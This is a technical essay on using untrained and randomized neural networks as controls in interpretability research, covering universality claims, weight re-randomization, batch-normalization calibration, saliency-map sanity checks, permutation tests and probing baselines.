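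The untrained control also provides no estimate of the 0.9. Sober and Steel's results show why this matters. Two evolutionary processes can make a trait equally common but differ in how strongly a shared trait supports common ancestry, because they differ in how probable the match is if there was a common ancestor. To estimate the 0.9, researchers would need pairs of networks that they know have learned the same structure, which they could perhaps get by training networks on artificial data with a known structure.

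The third, more serious complication is that "no shared learning" should mean that both networks were trained and learned different things, and untrained networks are only a stand-in for such pairs. They may agree more often than those pairs would if training would have erased some of the initial agreement, or less often if the architecture pushes training towards similar results regardless of the data.

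### Learned, in the data, or a natural kind

Discussions of universality often run together three conclusions about a shared feature:

- Training produced it.
- It reflects structure in the data.
- It is a natural kind, a grouping that exists independently of our classifying.

Chemical elements are a standard example of natural kinds. Weeds are not one, because a weed is just a plant that somebody doesn't want.

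None of these conclusions follows from another. Attention sinks appear during training, but they seem to come from how attention works rather than from any pattern in language. Two photographs of the same beach have similar pixels, a similarity in the data that no network had to learn. If a photo agency stamps its logo on all its pictures of horses, two networks trained on those pictures may both learn to detect the logo. That feature is learned and reflects the data, but it doesn't correspond to a natural kind.

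Culcu (2025), in *Bridging Philosophy and Machine Learning*, contrasts the view that networks discover structure that exists independently in nature with the view that people impose this structure through their choice of architecture and training procedure. Huh and colleagues are closer to the first view, since they relate their hypothesis to "convergent realism", the idea that science converges on the truth.

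A high score for untrained networks directly weakens the conclusion that training produced the feature. It weakens the conclusion about data much less, because the untrained networks' agreement may come from structure they preserve in the inputs. But we can no longer be sure that the agreement comes from the data rather than the architecture. A high untrained score also indirectly weakens the case for natural kinds, which relies on networks with different designs and training arriving at the same grouping. If they already agreed before training, there is less to explain. The grouping might still be a natural kind, but the agreement would be weak evidence that it is.

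A low untrained score helps support the first conclusion but gives little evidence that the features correspond to natural kinds. In the study by Mahner and colleagues, where untrained networks scored low, human raters judged that 80% of the most universal dimensions grouped images by a shared object or concept, in some cases together with a shared appearance. But these concepts included food and household objects as well as animals. Whether something is a household object depends on what people do with it, so it is hard to see this category as a division that exists in nature independently of people, even if every vision model represents it.

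*The Umwelt Representation Hypothesis* (Bosch, Sommers and colleagues, 2026) offers an explanation of agreement that doesn't need natural kinds. An animal's *Umwelt* is the part of the world that it can sense and act on and that matters to it. For example, a bee sees ultraviolet patterns on flowers that humans can't see. The paper extends the idea to artificial networks, whose constraints include their architecture, training data and objective. On this account, systems agree where their constraints overlap and differ systematically elsewhere, rather than converging on one best description of the world. Some representations may still be universal, such as that of a solid obstacle, which vision, touch and echolocation can all detect. An untrained network removes the effects of data and objective, so it can help measure how much of the agreement comes from architecture. However, it can't tell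 us whether the agreement due to training comes from a shared reality or from similar training sets.

### Objections to the control

#### Structure from the inputs is still structure in the world

If two untrained networks agree because both give photographs of beaches similar representations, their agreement reflects a real resemblance among beaches. It seems odd to subtract that agreement as a nuisance.

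The objection is right about the data, but it doesn't support the claim about learning. A universality claim is about what networks come to share through training, and resemblance among the photographs isn't enough to establish that. Running the same analysis on the raw inputs shows how much of the agreement the inputs alone could produce.

A better response from defenders of universality is that Huh and colleagues' main evidence is a trend. More capable models agree more with one another, and a fixed contribution from the inputs can't explain an increase. However, agreement between untrained networks may also rise with network size, so researchers would need to test an untrained version of each model to know whether the trend remains after accounting for this.

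The inputs are also a less obvious explanation for agreement when one network receives pictures and the other receives captions. Similar pictures often have similar captions, but the pictures may be similar because they share blue pixels, and the captions because they share the word "sea". Random layers do not necessarily preserve these two kinds of similarity in matching ways. A low untrained score in such a comparison would support the improbability premise quite strongly.

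#### Researchers chose architectures that suit the world

Convolution works well on photographs partly because a dog can appear anywhere in a picture. Researchers tried many designs and kept those that performed well, so agreement between networks that comes from convolution may still reflect a fact about the world. If so, that fact was built into the networks by researchers' choice of design rather than learned in training.

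Information can enter a network through its design, so a score of 0.6 for an untrained network doesn't mean that 0.6 of the agreement is an artefact.

But on this objection, it was the designers who learned what suits photographs, and the two networks inherited it from them. Sober and Steel's derivation assumes that separate ancestors are independent of each other, and two networks with the same design are not. Ten convolutional networks that all tolerate shifts therefore provide one piece of evidence about convolution and the world, not ten. Researchers also choose designs because they run fast on available chips or are easy to train, so an architecture may be popular for reasons other than its fit with the world.

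#### Equal scores can hide different content

Suppose two untrained networks and two trained networks are shown four photographs: a dog in bright light, a dog in dim light, a car in bright light and a car in dim light. The untrained networks both group the photographs by brightness, and the trained networks both group them by object. Within each pair, the networks have identical similarity tables, so each pair gets a perfect score. Someone who looked only at the scores would conclude that training had added nothing, although it had changed which photographs the networks group together.

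Comparing a trained network with its own untrained version reveals the change. If two photographs have similarity 1 when they are in the same group and 0 otherwise, the correlation between the trained and untrained similarity tables is −0.5. Equal agreement scores before and after training therefore don't establish that the agreement has the same source, so researchers should make this comparison too.

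The example doesn't restore the original argument, however. A perfect score is weak evidence of shared learning here, because untrained networks get one too. The better evidence is that both trained networks group the photographs by object, but the untrained networks don't. The improbability premise can therefore be true of a detailed description of what the networks share even when it is false of a score.

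The objection also has a more philosophical version. Some theories hold that what an internal state represents depends on the function it acquired through its history. *The Concept of Representation in ML* discusses a well-known problem for these theories, Donald Davidson's Swampman, an exact duplicate of a person that lightning accidentally creates in a swamp. Swampman has no history, so on these theories his brain states would represent nothing. The philosopher Nicholas Shea answers that those states could come to represent things once Swampman started to interact with his surroundings and learn from feedback.

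An untrained network, like Swampman, has no history of learning. On Shea's view, a unit that responds to faces in a random network might represent nothing, while a trained unit with the same responses represents faces. A similarity score would not detect this difference. It would not detect such differences between trained networks either, so anyone who accepts the objection should also stop using similarity scores as evidence of what trained networks represent.

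#### The control shows the starting point, not the steering

An architecture can affect learning even if it has little visible effect at initialization. Experiments by Teney and colleagues suggest that it influences training as well as the starting function, so two networks might begin with no similarity and still end up alike.

This objection seems correct. A low untrained score shows that the networks did not agree from the start, but not whether the data or the architecture led them to agree later. To separate these two influences, researchers have to train networks of one design on different data and networks of different designs on the same data. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* makes a related recommendation, to use full randomization, shuffled labels, partly trained networks and networks with only some blocks reset as comparisons that each test something different.

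A high untrained score is easier to interpret in this respect. It shows that the networks could agree without learning, which is enough to undermine the improbability premise for that score, whatever effect the architecture has during training.

### Realist and instrumentalist readings

How much a high untrained score weakens the argument also depends on what features are thought to be. *Realism* about features holds that they exist in the network and that researchers discover them. *Instrumentalism* treats them as a useful way to describe the network. The same division exists in neuroscience, where *Is the free-energy principle a formal theory of semantics?* (2020) describes instrumentalism as the view that neural representations are useful fictions.

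A realist who relied on agreement to show that features are real would lose that argument, at least for the measure that gave the high score. She could still believe in the features. She might suspect that the measure is too coarse, as in the example of the dogs and cars, and look for one that distinguishes trained from untrained networks. Or she might accept that some features are real but unlearned, such as the shift tolerance of a convolutional network. In either case she needs other evidence that favours her description over its rivals.

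An instrumentalist would care less about where the agreement came from. If two models agree because they have the same architecture, a description of a feature in one may still apply to the other. But the high score for untrained networks suggests that the description may fail on a model with a different architecture, even one trained on the same data.

Arguments from usefulness also need a control. Suppose a list of features helps a researcher predict which photographs a trained classifier will mislabel. If a list drawn from an untrained network helps just as much, the first list may still be useful, but its usefulness is no reason to think it describes what the classifier learned.

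## Choosing and building the untrained network

The obvious control for measuring how much two networks would agree without learning is the trained network as it was before its first training step. But besides teaching a network about its inputs, training changes the size of the weights, the spread of the activations and the constants that some layers store. Each of these changes can raise or lower the agreement score. Researchers can build the control in several ways, which remove different effects of training.

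### What each option keeps and removes

Some developers publish a model's starting weights along with its trained ones. Pythia, a family of open language models, includes a "step-0" checkpoint with the starting weights for each model. Training began from this exact network, so it suits before-and-after comparisons, but one checkpoint can't show how much a score varies between random initializations.

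Researchers need fresh draws, which are untrained networks made with the model's original initialization procedure and new random seeds. A fresh draw takes almost no compute because there is no training to run. The procedure must be the original one because a software library's default spread for the weights may differ from the one the model's developers used.

A re-randomized network starts from trained weights. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) replaced the entries of each weight matrix in a trained Pythia model with normally distributed random numbers that had the same mean and variance. In a second version, they kept the trained embeddings, the matrices that turn tokens into activations at the start of the model and activations into predictions at the end. This version retains a good deal of what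 the model learned. For example, if training has placed the embeddings of "Paris" and "Lyon" close together, random layers will tend to keep their activations close.

Another option is to shuffle the entries within each trained matrix, as in the search for number-selective units in AlexNet. Shuffling keeps even the rare, very large weights that a normal distribution would almost never produce. The program has to move individual weights rather than whole rows. Each row holds all the incoming weights of one unit, so moving rows only reorders the units and leaves the layer's similarity table unchanged.

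The last two options remove only part of the learning. Researchers can randomize a network one layer at a time, starting at the output, or use a checkpoint saved partway through training.

| Control | Keeps | Removes | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step-0 checkpoint | Architecture and the exact starting weights | All effects of training | What did training change in this network? |
| Fresh draw | Architecture and the distribution of starting weights | All effects of training, and the particular starting point | What do untrained networks of this design score, and how much does the score vary? |
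| Re-randomized with matched mean and variance | Architecture and the overall size of each trained matrix | The arrangement of the weights and any unusually large values | Could the trained weight scale alone produce the result? |
| Re-randomized with trained embeddings | The same, plus what the model learned about single tokens | What the layers in between learned | Do those layers add anything to the embeddings? |
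| Shuffled entries | Every trained weight value | The position of each value | Does the result depend on how the weights are arranged? |
| Randomized from the output down | The layers not yet reached | Learned weights in the layers above | Which layers does the result depend on? |
| Partly trained checkpoint | What the network had learned by then | Later learning | When in training did the result appear? |

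Randomizing layers from the output down is useful for results that depend on the network's output, but a poor choice for studying a representation in the middle of the network. In a 12-layer network, for example, the activations of layer 5 depend only on layers 1 to 5, so the score does not change until the procedure reaches layer 5. Starting at the input, or resetting one layer at a time, is a better way to find out which layers a representation depends on.

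Heap and colleagues also built a control that keeps the trained weights but replaces a token's embedding with new random numbers each time the token appears. This control shows what an analysis returns when the activations carry no consistent information about the text. Its score should be near chance, and it provides little evidence about what training contributes.

### Weight scale

Trained weights often differ in size from initial ones, and this difference alone can affect a score. Weight size doesn't affect cosine similarities in a ReLU network without biases, but it can in a transformer, because each block adds its output to a running total called the residual stream.

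Two random networks that differ only in weight scale could give very different scores on any test that depends on recognizing the token, because the scale affects how much of the last layer's output comes from the token's embedding. In an invented example, the embedding has length 1 and each of 24 blocks adds a vector of length s in an unrelated direction. The embedding then accounts for a fraction 1/(1 + 24s²) of the squared length of the final total. That fraction is 81% if s is 0.1, which makes the last layer mostly a copy of the embedding, but 4% if s is 1.

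The scale of the weights also affects attention. An attention step computes a score for each earlier position and converts the scores into shares that add up to 1. With only two positions whose scores differ by 0.1, the shares are about 52% and 48%. Quadrupling both sets of weights that produce the scores multiplies the difference by 16, to 1.6, and the shares become about 83% and 17%. A random network with small weights therefore averages over positions almost evenly, while one with large weights gives some arbitrary positions much larger shares than others.

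Heap and colleagues measured several properties of sparse autoencoders trained on these models and found that the re-randomized models were closer to the trained ones than the step-0 models were, especially at larger sizes. They suspect weight scale is the reason, because their procedure preserves the scale of the trained weights and step-0 weights lack it, but they did not test this separately.

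Matching the mean and variance preserves the average size of the weights in a matrix but not how strongly the matrix stretches particular directions, so some differences in scale can remain. Suppose the squared entries of a 1,000 by 1,000 matrix add up to 1. If training has concentrated the matrix on a single direction, it multiplies the length of inputs along that direction by 1. A random matrix with the same sum of squares multiplies the length of any input by at most about 0.06. Shuffling the trained entries usually destroys this concentration too.

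If a trained network scores higher than fresh draws from the initialization distribution but no higher than re-randomized networks matched to its weight scale, that scale is a plausible explanation for its advantage. The advantage is still a real effect of training, but a larger average weight is hardly the kind of structure that a universality claim is about. Running both controls takes little compute, and if they give similar results, weight scale is less of a concern.

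### Batch normalization

Many convolutional networks contain batch normalization, a step that gives each unit's activations a standard mean and spread. For an incoming value x it computes

y = γ · (x − m)/√(v + ε) + β

where m and v are a mean and a variance, γ and β are a scale and a shift that the network learns, and ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. During training, m and v come from the current batch of images, and the layer also keeps a running average of both. Once training is over, researchers switch the network to evaluation mode, in which the layer uses the stored averages.

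A new network has not processed any images, so its stored mean is 0 and its stored variance is 1. The initial γ and β are usually 1 and 0, and with these values the formula gives y ≈ x. An untrained network in evaluation mode therefore has, in effect, no normalization, whereas the trained network it is compared with does.

The difference can change what the network computes. Suppose a unit's values over a set of photographs are roughly normal, with a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.5. Without working normalization, about 98% of them are positive and pass through the next ReLU unchanged. With correct statistics, the normalization layer subtracts 1 and divides by 0.5, so the ReLU sets about half of them to zero.

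To avoid this, researchers can calibrate the network by running images through it in training mode without updating the weights. Leutenegger (2026), in *Evaluation Resolution Confounds Learning-Rule Comparisons in Model–Brain RSA of Early Visual Cortex*, did this with 50 batches and then checked that the convolutional weights were unchanged to the last bit. The calibration weighted all batches equally, whereas the default running average gives more weight to recent ones.

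The network had three convolutional blocks. Before calibration, the stored variance was wrong by a factor of 7 in the first block, 37 in the second and 202 in the third. It makes sense that the error grows, because without normalization nothing corrects the scale between blocks.

Leutenegger compared these networks with brain scans of people looking at photographs. The uncalibrated network's similarity to the primary visual cortex, measured with RSA, was 0.053. Calibration lowered it by 0.003 to 0.019, depending on the calibration images and their resolution. Calibrating on the test photographs gave almost perfect statistics but caused the largest drop, 0.030 under a slightly different scoring convention. Leutenegger does not settle why better statistics did not improve the match.

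The measure matters too. In one of the three people scanned, Leutenegger (2026), in *Whether untrained networks beat trained ones at V1*, found a difference of 0.047 between the calibrated and uncalibrated networks with RSA, but only 0.002 with a fitted regression. (The same follow-up traced the original study's apparent advantage for untrained networks to analysis choices.)

A calibrated network normalizes more like the trained one, but it isn't entirely untrained. Leutenegger's network has 224 filters, so calibration takes 448 numbers from the images, a mean and a variance for each filter. That is very little compared with what training stores in the weights. Still, the calibration images should not include the test images, and a study should say which version it used. If researchers re-randomize a trained network's weights but keep its normalization statistics, those statistics will no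 longer match the network's activations.

Software can also leave a network in the wrong mode. In Leutenegger's earlier experiments, two of the five kinds of network stayed in training mode despite the command to switch to evaluation mode, so their response to a photograph depended on which other photographs were in the same batch. Correcting the error substantially changed the results for both. Most transformers avoid these problems because they use layer normalization, which computes its statistics from each input separately and stores none.

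### The randomization test for saliency maps

A well-known use of randomized networks is to test explanation methods such as saliency maps, which show how much each pixel of an image mattered to a network's decision. The simplest kind uses the gradient, which measures how much the score for a class, such as "junco", would change if a pixel became slightly brighter. If a method produces the same map for a trained network and a random one, the map can't reveal what the trained network learned.

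Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, used this idea to test a range of methods. In one experiment they randomized Inception v3, an image classifier, in 17 steps from the output layer back toward the input, comparing the new saliency maps with the originals at each step. They also randomized single layers while leaving the rest alone, and repeated the tests on smaller networks that classify handwritten digits and pictures of clothes. They drew the new weights from a normal distribution with the extreme values cut off, and a uniform distribution gave the same results.

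In a second test, Adebayo and colleagues trained a network on shuffled training labels until it had memorized more than 95% of them. Shuffling removed the relationship between images and labels, so the network memorized the labels without learning which images belong together.

Plain gradients passed both tests, and so did Grad-CAM, which produces a coarse map from the last convolutional layer. Guided backpropagation failed. This variant of the gradient method discards negative values on the way back through each ReLU, and its maps hardly changed even when every weight was random. On hand X-rays, guided backpropagation maps from a trained network and a completely random one were virtually indistinguishable. Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies guided backpropagation maps by Grad-CAM maps, also failed.

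Integrated gradients averages the gradient over a series of images between a blank image and the real one, then multiplies the average by the difference between those two images. After randomization, a viewer could still make out the bird in the picture. But the signs of the values, which show whether a pixel counted for or against the class, became unrelated to the original signs almost as soon as the top layers were randomized.

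Whether a method passes also depends on how one compares the maps. Adebayo and colleagues count Grad-CAM as passing, but by structural similarity, a measure of how alike two pictures look, its maps were among those that changed least, as were the maps of the two methods that failed.

An analysis of a one-layer convolutional network helps explain the failures. In a uniform patch of an image, neighbouring ReLUs are all on or all off, so the gradient is the same throughout. At an edge, which ReLUs are on changes, and so does the gradient. The gradient map therefore outlines objects whatever the filter's weights are. Adebayo and colleagues compare the failing methods to edge detectors, which find outlines without any training.

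### Disputes over the saliency test

The test first appeared, with a broader conclusion, in the workshop paper *Local Explanation Methods for Deep Neural Networks Lack Sensitivity to Parameter Values* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018). The team compared maps for 200 images from each dataset and reported that random and trained networks gave similar explanations. They conjectured that the maps mostly reflect low-level features, which depend heavily on the architecture.

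Sundararajan and Taly (2018) argued that the similarity came from the workshop paper's analysis, at least for integrated gradients on handwritten digits. The analysis ignored the signs of the values and included every pixel. About 80% of the pixels in a digit image are black, and when the blank image is also black, integrated gradients gives those pixels a value of exactly zero in any network. Two maps that share so many zeros have a rank correlation of about 0.98 even if their other values are unrelated.

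When Sundararajan and Taly kept the signs, the correlation fell to zero. When they ignored the signs but left out the black pixels, it fell to about 0.4. This correlation remained because both maps contain the brightness of the image as a factor, and multiplying the same images by random numbers gave 0.42. The full paper by Adebayo and colleagues reports results with and without signs and draws a narrower conclusion. The same problem can affect a comparison between untrained networks. Any value the method fixes in advance will raise the agreement, and here such values accounted for most of it.

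Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, raised a different objection. In a picture of a single digit, the correct saliency map highlights the digit, and a random network's map may highlight it too because the picture contains nothing else. The two maps then agree because of the task, so their agreement is not evidence for or against the saliency method.

They therefore designed tasks in which the correct map would differ from a random network's. In one, they deleted the bottom half of some digits and trained a network to detect the deletion. In another, they put two objects side by side, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only one determined the label. Guided backpropagation now gave clearly different maps for trained and random networks, and the trained network's maps highlighted the object that determined the label.

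These experiments show that guided backpropagation can depend on what a network has learned. They cover two methods and rely mostly on looking at example maps, so they don't show that guided backpropagation is reliable on ordinary photographs, where it had failed. Yona and Greenfeld also conclude that the test may be too weak to choose between methods if nearly all of them pass on a suitable task.

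Later descriptions of the test differ on how to randomize the weights. *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024), a review, allows either new random weights or a shuffle of a layer's trained weights. *One Wave To Explain Them All* (2024) resets each layer to its initial value. Two papers that report the same test may therefore have used different controls.

### A hypothesis test against random networks

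If researchers drew only one random network, a higher score for the trained network could still be luck. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* proposes a way to deal with this. Its title refers to a 2009 study in which researchers showed a dead salmon photographs of people in social situations and asked it to judge their emotions. They used functional MRI, which records a signal from thousands of small cubes of tissue, called voxels. The analysis tests each voxel separately, so some will pass by chance, just as some units would in the search for face-selective ones. Because the researchers' analysis did not correct for the number of tests, some of the salmon's voxels seemed to respond.

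Correcting for the number of tests would have dealt with the salmon, but not with structure that random networks really contain. For that, the comparison has to be with random networks themselves. The test has four steps:

1. Choose a way of generating null networks, such as fresh draws of all the weights.
2. Choose a test statistic, a number that measures how well the finding holds. For a probe it could be accuracy on new examples.
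3. Run the whole analysis on the trained network and on B null networks.
4. Compute p = (1 + number of null scores at least as high as the trained score)/(B + 1).

If training made no difference to the score, the trained network would be one more draw like the untrained ones, and each of the B + 1 networks would be equally likely to rank first. The trained network would then rank first with probability 1/(B + 1), whatever the distribution of scores.

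Three random networks can never give a p-value below 1/4, however much higher the trained network scores. Reaching 0.05 takes at least 19 random networks, and with exactly 19, all of them must score lower than the trained network. If one of the 19 matches or beats it, p is 2/20, or 0.10. With 100 random networks, p can be as low as about 0.01.

A researcher who tests 12 layers separately and applies a Bonferroni correction needs p ≤ 0.05/12 in a layer, which takes at least 239 untrained networks. If she instead uses the score of each network's best layer as the test statistic, 19 are enough again. When the test measures agreement between networks, each null score comes from a pair, so 19 independent scores require 38 untrained networks. Five networks can be paired in ten ways, but the ten scores are not independent, since each network appears in four pairs.

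A paired design can work with fewer networks if the researchers can train several. Leutenegger trained networks from five seeds and compared each with an untrained network from the same seed. If training had no systematic effect, each difference would be as likely to be positive as negative, and all five would point in the predicted direction with probability 1/32, or about 0.03. Using five trained networks also supports a broader conclusion than the test in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, which evaluates whether one particular trained network stands out from untrained ones.

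### Whether full randomization is too easy to beat

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* itself calls the correction of such artifacts a "low bar". Full randomization removes everything training did at once, so a trained network's higher score shows only that training affected the score in some way. If random networks all score nearly the same, even a tiny advantage can be statistically significant. Suppose 100 random networks have probe accuracies between 59.5% and 60.5%, and the trained network reaches 61%. The p-value is about 0.01, but training has added only about one percentage point.

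Even so, some results fail this easy test. The paper applies it to BERT, an early language model from Google, using 100 random versions. Probes for whether a film review is positive or negative did much better than guessing on every layer of the trained model, but their results were not statistically distinguishable from those on the random versions at any layer. Probes for parts of speech distinguished the trained model from the random ones only in the middle layers. Much of the information about parts of speech is available from the word itself, and random layers preserve it.

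The third example keeps the trained embeddings, and it shows how the choice of null changes the question. The task was to predict the latitude and longitude of places from their names, using a small Pythia model. The embeddings alone explained about 45% of the variation. After they passed through random layers, the figure fell to about 38%. The final trained layers scored higher than the random layers by about 25 standard deviations of the random scores. With 100 random networks, the p-value could not have gone below 0.01, so it can't show how large this gap is. A study should report the size of the difference alongside the p-value.

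If these researchers had also replaced the embeddings, the control would have been even easier to beat, and the trained model's lead would have included everything the embeddings had learned about places. Keeping the embeddings makes the test harder, but if the trained model didn't beat the control, that would show only that its later layers had added nothing detectable, not that the model had learned no geography.

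Other nulls are harder to beat for particular claims. A random rotation of a layer's activations, for example, mixes the units together. If a researcher claims that single units track single features, her method should score worse on the rotated activations. The rotation can't test claims about the overall structure of a representation, because it leaves the similarity table unchanged. It requires no new network. Another null, resetting one block of layers, requires only another pass over the data.

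For universality, fresh draws are a sensible place to start because they directly test whether networks that have learned nothing would agree as much as trained ones. A harder test is needed only if the trained networks score higher. They should then be compared with matched re-randomized networks, in case the advantage comes from the size of the weights.

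## Running probes on untrained networks

A probe is probably the simplest analysis to run on an untrained network. The researcher first passes labelled sentences through the trained network, without changing its weights, and records the activations for each word. She then trains the probe to predict each word's label, such as its part of speech, from those activations, and measures its accuracy on new sentences. For the control, she repeats the whole procedure with the untrained network, training a new probe on its activations.

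Probes on untrained networks often score surprisingly well, mainly because the probe itself is trained on thousands of labelled examples. It can learn much of the task from those examples as long as the activations distinguish one word from another.

### What a probe can read from random activations

Suppose an untrained network gives each word a random vector of 500 numbers. The cosine between two such vectors is typically about 0.04 away from zero, so a classifier can respond to the vector for "river" and hardly react to the others. With enough training sentences, it learns something like a lookup table, in which "river" is a noun and "quickly" is an adverb. The grammatical information in this table comes from the training labels, since the network only provides a distinct vector for each word.

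Most words nearly always have the same part of speech, so a lookup table can predict it well. In *Language Modeling Teaches You More Syntax than Translation Does*, Zhang and Bowman (2018) tagged words in a standard set of labelled Wall Street Journal articles by giving each word its most common tag in the training sentences. This was right for 89.9% of the words, so a probe that recovers only the identity of each word should get about 90%.

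The number of activations matters too. Wieting and Kiela (2019), in *No Training Required*, base their random networks on an insight that Thomas Cover published in 1965, that a classification problem usually becomes easier for a linear classifier after a nonlinear mapping into more dimensions. Cover's counting formula makes this precise. Take N examples with d features each, in no special alignment. Of the 2ᴺ ways to sort them into two classes, a linear classifier without a constant term can produce

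2 · Σ C(N − 1, k), with k running from 0 to d − 1

where C(N − 1, k) is the number of ways to choose k things out of N − 1. For 2,000 examples, that is almost none of the possible sortings with 500 features, exactly half of them with 1,000, and all of them with 2,000. So a linear probe on a wide layer can fit any labels it is given, including meaningless ones.

A probe can fit its training labels and still make wrong predictions for new sentences. To predict correctly, it needs inputs with the same label to have similar activations. Random layers partly meet this requirement because they preserve much of the similarity between inputs.

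### How much data the probe gets

Zhang and Bowman studied LSTMs, networks that read a sentence one word at a time and carry a state forward. They trained LSTMs on several tasks, including translation and predicting the next word, and used an untrained one as a baseline. The probe had one hidden layer of 1,000 units and predicted either a word's part of speech, from 45 options, or its "supertag", from 1,327. Supertags describe how a word combines with its neighbours, so they depend more on context.

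Probes trained on all the labelled data did nearly as well on the untrained network as on the trained ones. Zhang and Bowman then retrained the probes on 10% and 1% of the sentences. The table gives accuracies for the lookup table, for the first layer of one untrained LSTM, and for the first layer of a language model trained on 63 million sentences.

| Task and share of labelled data | Lookup table | Untrained | Trained |
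|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech, 100% | 89.9% | 93.7% | 96.7% |
| Part of speech, 10% | 88.6% | 90.5% | 96.0% |
| Part of speech, 1% | 81.8% | 74.5% | 94.8% |
| Supertag, 100% | 71.6% | 85.4% | 93.0% |
| Supertag, 10% | 68.3% | 77.0% | 90.1% |
| Supertag, 1% | 62.3% | 60.9% | 83.9% |

For parts of speech, the trained network's lead over the untrained one grows from 3 percentage points to 20 as the probe is given less training data. A probe on random activations has to learn words and combinations of words more or less one at a time. In the trained network, words used in similar ways presumably have similar activations, so a probe trained on a few labelled nouns can recognize many others.

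With 1% of the data, the untrained layer did worse on parts of speech than the lookup table, and worse than the network's random word vectors, which scored 79.1%. The LSTM mixes earlier words into each activation, so the same word gets a different vector in every sentence. This mostly makes the word harder to recognize when the probe has little data, but with plenty of data the probe can use the extra information, which would explain the 14-point gain over the lookup table on supertags.

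Zhang and Bowman tested the memorization account by training probes to identify a neighbouring word from the activations. Probes on the trained LSTMs all did worse than probes on the untrained ones. The trained networks therefore retained less information about nearby words but still gave better tags, so memorizing word combinations can't explain their advantage.

Training does not always help, though. LSTMs trained to reproduce their input sentence reached at most 93.1% on part-of-speech tagging with all the data, slightly below the untrained network.

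The untrained LSTMs also showed a difference between layers that could be mistaken for a product of learning. Earlier work had found that the first layer of translation networks is better than the second for predicting parts of speech. Zhang and Bowman saw the same order in most of their trained networks, but also in the untrained one (93.7% for the first layer and 90.5% for the second). They conclude that the order may come from properties of a deep LSTM. A claim that all networks arrange grammar in the same order of layers therefore needs an untrained control as much as a claim about accuracy does.

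### Sentence encoders with random weights

Wieting and Kiela asked how much training improves a sentence encoder, a network that turns a sentence into one vector. They combined pretrained word vectors using three encoders with random weights. The simplest multiplies each word vector by the same random matrix and pools the results, ignoring word order. The second is a random LSTM, and the third is an echo state network, a random recurrent network with settings chosen so that the influence of earlier words fades.

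Two well-known trained encoders served as the comparison for the random ones: InferSent, which learned from labelled sentence pairs, and SkipThought, which took around a month to train. Averaged over ten standard tasks, such as judging film reviews, InferSent beat the best random encoder by only 1.7 points. SkipThought scored 0.4 points below the best random encoder, though it used older word vectors.

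The results on probing tasks differ a lot from one property to another.

| Property | Random projection | Random LSTM | Echo state network | InferSent | SkipThought |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which of 1,000 words the sentence contains | 97.1% | 94.1% | 92.4% | 93.5% | 79.9% |
| Tense of the main verb | 86.3% | 86.6% | 86.6% | 86.8% | 90.2% |
| Sentence length, in six ranges | 64.4% | 72.8% | 78.8% | 80.6% | 79.9% |
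| Whether two adjacent words have changed places | 49.8% | 55.2% | 62.9% | 57.3% | 69.4% |
| Whether another word has replaced a noun or verb | 49.5% | 49.7% | 49.7% | 53.0% | 54.5% |

Random encoders do best on tasks that can be solved by recognizing certain words. The random projection ignores word order, so it performs at chance in detecting whether two words have been swapped. Random recurrent networks retain some information about order, and one of them, the echo state network, beat InferSent on that task. Detecting a replaced word depends on information about which words usually go together. All three random encoders were at chance on this task, and the trained encoders were only slightly better.

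Wieting and Kiela tuned the random encoders' settings on validation data, and the echo state network had more settings to tune, so the comparison somewhat favors it. They also note that a fair baseline must have as many dimensions as the trained encoder. Pooling the 300-dimensional word vectors gave 87.5% on the word-content task, and randomly projecting them to 4,096 dimensions raised this to 97.1%.

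### Position in untrained transformers

A probe can also find information in a random network that isn't in the network's input vectors. *Latent Positional Information is in the Self-Attention Variance of Transformer Language Models* (Chi, Fan and colleagues, 2023) tested a GPT-style transformer without positional embeddings, the vectors that normally mark each token's place in the text. The transformer's weights were random, and its inputs were random vectors instead of words. A small probe still predicted each token's position in a 512-token sequence more accurately than always guessing the middle, which is off by 128 positions on average. The probe was more accurate on networks with more layers.

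The information comes from the causal mask, the rule that each position can attend only to itself and earlier positions. Untrained attention roughly averages over those positions, and the variance of the average at position m shrinks as 1/m, the effect to which Li and colleagues traced attention sinks. The network then adds this average to the token's own vector. With the GPT settings that Chi and colleagues analyse, the variance of each number in the sum is

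σ² + d²σ⁴/m

where d = 768 is the width of the network and σ = 0.02 is the standard deviation of the weights and input vectors. Attention contributes 99.6% of the variance at position 1 but only about 32% at position 512. Layer normalization evens out the total variance but not this changing mixture, so a classifier can still work out m.

The formula also explains why late positions are harder to predict. The attention term halves between positions 1 and 2 but changes by only about 0.25% between positions 400 and 401. In BERT, every position attends to the whole text, so the term is the same everywhere and can't be used to predict position.

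The similarity between these averages is a second clue to position. The averages at positions m and n, with m smaller than n, share m vectors, and for independent inputs their correlation is √(m/n). It is 0.995 for positions 100 and 101 and 0.5 for positions 100 and 400, so neighbouring positions have similar activations. *Position Information Emerges in Causal Transformers Without Positional Encodings* (2025) attributes position information to this kind of similarity between nearby embeddings and reports results for each layer, both at initialization and after training.

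Chi and colleagues also examined a trained model and found that its lowest layer still followed the theory closely, but its higher layers departed from it. So if a probe finds position information in the lower layers of ten trained language models, the causal mask alone may explain this.

### Word forms in 42 languages

In *Morphosyntactic Probing of Multilingual BERT Models*, Acs, Hamerlik and colleagues (2023) probed two transformers, multilingual BERT (mBERT) and XLM-RoBERTa, each trained on about 100 languages. They built 247 tasks in 42 languages, such as predicting the tense of an English verb or the case of a Finnish noun in a sentence. Each task had 2,000 training examples. No target word appeared in both the training and test sets, so a probe could not rely on memorized words, although it could still use familiar endings.

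| | mBERT | XLM-RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|
| Most frequent answer | 41.0% | 41.0% |
| All weights random | 67.0% | 70.1% |
| Trained embeddings, random layers | 73.5% | 74.7% |
| Trained | 90.4% | 91.8% |

In experiments by Acs and colleagues, probes on fully random networks were at least 26 points more accurate than always guessing the most frequent answer. Shuffling the words of each sentence or hiding the target word's neighbours changed these probes' accuracy by less than one point, so they were relying almost entirely on the target word itself.

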